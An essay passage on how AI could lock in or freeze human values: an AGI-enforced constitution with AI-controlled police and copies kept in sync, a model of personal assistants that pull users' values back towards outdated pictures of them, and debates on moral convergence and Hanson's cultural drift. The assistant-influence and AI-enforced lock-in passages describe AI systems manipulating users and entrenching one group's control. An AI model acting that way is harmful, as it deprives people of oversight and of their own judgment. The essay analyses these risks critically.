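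The pessimist had the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. A long-term average describes most years well, but people could lock in their values permanently during a single unusual year. Suppose upheavals take up 10% of years. If lock-in were equally likely in any year, there would be a 10% chance that it happened during an upheaval. If it were three times as likely in a year of upheaval as in any other year, the chance would be 25%.

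### How AI could make values permanent

In the past, nobody could fix a society's values for thousands of years. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can, would make this technically feasible. They think AGI could preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and that institutions built from it could pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

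Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, explains how this might work if one country, company or alliance dominated the world:

1. The rulers write down the rules they want to keep, which can be as detailed as a constitution.
2. Developers build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
3. The rulers put it in charge, or make every police and military robot obey the constitution. The AI systems also stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
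4. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
5. As the working systems learn and change, the original AGI checks that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

Copying makes digital information very durable. Suppose there are seven copies, each with a 0.1% chance of an error in a particular digit between checks, and each check corrects errors by majority vote. The digit ends up wrong only if at least four copies have it wrong at the same check. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 29 billion per check. But the copies would also preserve any mistake in the original.

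MacAskill thinks several other causes of change could also end. Rulers now die and can't fully control what their successors want, but advanced technology might let them live indefinitely or design the next generation to share their values. A global power would face no foreign rivals. If people discovered every important technology, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order.

Rulers might not need a permanent system at first. A government that can stay in power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The table gives the chance of success under two invented assumptions about the risk of losing power in each period.

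| Periods | Total years | 10% risk in every period | Risk starts at 10% and halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk per period stays the same, the government eventually falls, but it could still last a very long time because each period is twice as long as the one before. Lasting rule becomes likely only if the government reduces the risk quickly.

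If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, past changes in values would stop being a guide to the future once someone used AGI in this way. The values held at that moment would matter far more than the direction in which values had been changing. If rulers had been able to lock in the laws of 1800, they could have made slavery permanent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that AI systems could lock in today's moral gaps in the same way. In its example, systems built in 2026 give too little weight to digital minds, and by the time people recognise the mistake in 2050, they can no longer change the systems.

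### Objections to lock-in

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point of his case that this century could be the most important ever. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*. That paper fills some of the gap, though nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

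The plan also depends on developers knowing how to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. If they can't, a copied and protected system might lock in a goal nobody wanted instead of the rulers' values. Even an AGI with the right goal would have to interpret its constitution in situations its writers never imagined, and reasonable interpretations could diverge widely over a million years.

No regime or set of values has escaped change so far, which is another reason to doubt that one ever will. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. But the ball settles because friction slows it and nobody spins the wheel again. His comparison works only if new technology, rival powers and people changing their minds stop disturbing society. He gives reasons to expect this, but no examples of it happening.

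Even if lock-in is feasible, it may not happen, because rulers with this power might decide to leave the future open. MacAskill doubts that all of them would, because people with power have so often tried to make their beliefs permanent. The crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Even people with generous values might feel obliged to lock them in, for fear that fascists would otherwise take over later. These motives make attempts at lock-in quite likely, but they are much weaker evidence that an attempt would succeed everywhere at once.

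Tarsney examined a more general objection, that the effects of present actions fade. People who raise it often treat extinction as an exception, but MacAskill thinks it is less of an exception than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he gives another species a better than even chance of eventually building a civilisation. Failing that, he gives aliens a chance of around 50% of settling our part of the universe. That leaves about a 25% chance that it stays empty. Extinction would then mostly change who lives here, which is the same kind of effect as locking in one set of values instead of another.

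### Assistants that hold people in place

Values might also change more slowly without any ruler planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant has a picture of its user's values, which it updates as the user changes. Because people trust an assistant that seems to understand them, it also pulls their values back towards that picture.

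In simplified form, the model has two equations:

change in the user's values = w × (E − V) + α × (M − V)

change in the assistant's picture = λ × (V − M)

V stands for the user's values and M for the assistant's picture of them. E stands for the values that best fit current conditions, and w for how quickly people learn from those conditions. α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user's values, and λ is how quickly it updates M. The full model adds random changes and the influence of friends.

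If conditions change at a steady pace, people's values trail behind them even without AI. Under these equations, the assistant makes the gap 1 + α/λ times as large. If α is 0.2, an assistant that updates slowly (λ = 0.05) makes the gap five times as large, while one that updates faster (λ = 0.5) makes it only 1.4 times as large. If the assistant never updated, the gap would keep growing, and with w at 0.1, people's values would change at only a third of the pace of conditions.

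The people in the model might not notice, because they use the assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change.

There is good evidence that AI influences people's opinions, but it doesn't show that AI would keep those opinions from changing. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. In another, short conversations with AI reduced firmly held beliefs in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Whether assistants slow moral change or speed it up will depend on how companies design them.

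### Would people converge on good values?

In *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the "Better Futures" essay series, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people are unlikely to agree eventually on what is good, even if nobody locks anything in and people have plenty of time and excellent AI advice. They thus disagree with optimists who might expect people to reach such agreement and then bring about what is good.

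"No Easy Eutopia" argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. To see why the range might be narrow, suppose there are ten separate moral questions, such as how to treat digital minds and how many people there should be, and that getting any one of them wrong loses most of the value. If people had a 90% chance of answering each correctly, they would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

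People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought suggests that this is partly because they are useful for almost any goal. For example, someone who wants people to have as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants them to get what they choose can both support curing malaria. With much more powerful technology, the first might want to create minds in constant bliss, while the second might think those minds lacked nearly everything that mattered.

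Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries abolished slavery partly because Britain pushed them to. A group that controlled its own distant star systems might face no such pressure.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that moral reflection has no common destination, which is much of what is in dispute. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, those thinkers are more like people taking different roads to the same town. We can't tell from past agreement which comparison is better, because nobody has yet taken moral reflection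 very far.

The trend towards liberal values doesn't settle whether an AI future would be good either. People judge the past by modern values, so they naturally see movement towards those values as progress. Forethought add that the trend may have been an accident of which countries industrialised first or won major wars. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now regard movement towards authoritarian values as progress.

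They think compromise is a more likely route to a very good future than full agreement. Suppose one group cares only about preserving Earth, and another wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere in the galaxy. Dividing everything equally would give each group half of what it cared about, but if the first group took Earth and the second took the rest, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works much less well when groups want to use the same resources in incompatible ways, and it would be impossible under a dictator who didn't have to bargain with anyone.

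In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. A future with 5% of the greatest possible value might still be far better than the present, so someone could accept both his estimate and the claim that life will keep improving. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is about whether people will reach the best outcomes, which would require them to try very hard.

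### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson thinks values may already be changing for the worse, even without AI. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower and argues that we have broken it.

Hanson argues that for most of history there were many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Now there are fewer distinct cultures, and peace and wealth let them survive harmful customs for longer. Activists and fashions also change values quickly. When selection weakens and change speeds up, values can drift in directions that make a society less able to survive. He calls such values maladaptive, and his main example is low fertility.

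He expects small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, to replace the mainstream eventually. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number has doubled roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 400 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* objects that a lot can happen in 50 to 100 years, and that the Amish might adopt liberal values as they grow. The projection is fragile, since a doubling time of 35 years would result in only about 21 million Amish in 200 years.

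In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson tests a related idea, that Western culture has been moving back towards the attitudes of hunter-gatherers. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in each of four periods since 1400 and to score whether each change was in that direction. This is a weak test because language models learn from what people have written, including theories like Hanson's, and because the earliest period is more than three times as long as the others but has the same number of changes.

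His argument is strongest on fertility, because a population that keeps having too few children must shrink. It is weaker on values in general, because adaptive customs can make people worse off, as farming did at first. Smaller families may shrink a society but make its members better off, by giving women more freedom and children more attention. AI could also reduce the harm from low fertility by doing the work that the unborn people would have done, though governments would then have one less reason to need people.

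Drift and lock-in also call for opposite remedies. Locking in some values might help if values are drifting somewhere dangerous, but it would be a disaster if current values contain serious mistakes. A forecaster who knew only that values had changed a lot since 1800 couldn't say whether drift or lock-in was the greater danger.

### What trends can't tell us about AI

Two centuries of progress give good reason to expect that people will go on getting healthier and less poor while economies still need them and no catastrophe intervenes. For what happens after that, a forecaster needs other kinds of evidence:

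| Claim about a future with advanced AI | What past trends show | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| People will live well even if nobody needs their work | Little, because wealth and the need for workers rose together | Who owns the AI systems, and whether citizens can still remove their leaders |
| Animals and digital minds will live well | Factory farming points the other way | Whether AI systems can suffer, and whether anyone has the power to speak for them |
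| Values will go on changing | They always have, but without AGI | Whether AI systems keep their goals when they learn, and whether rulers let them control police and armies |
| People will come to agree on what is good | Some agreement so far, partly from pressure and shared needs | Whether people with different values move closer together after long reflection |

Researchers can start collecting some of this evidence now, for example by giving people with opposing moral views the same AI adviser for a year and measuring whether their views move closer together. To separate the effect of the adviser's arguments from its influence, they would also need groups with advisers trained in different ways. If each group moved towards its own adviser's opinions, the agreement within each group would reflect the adviser's training more than any discovery about what is good.
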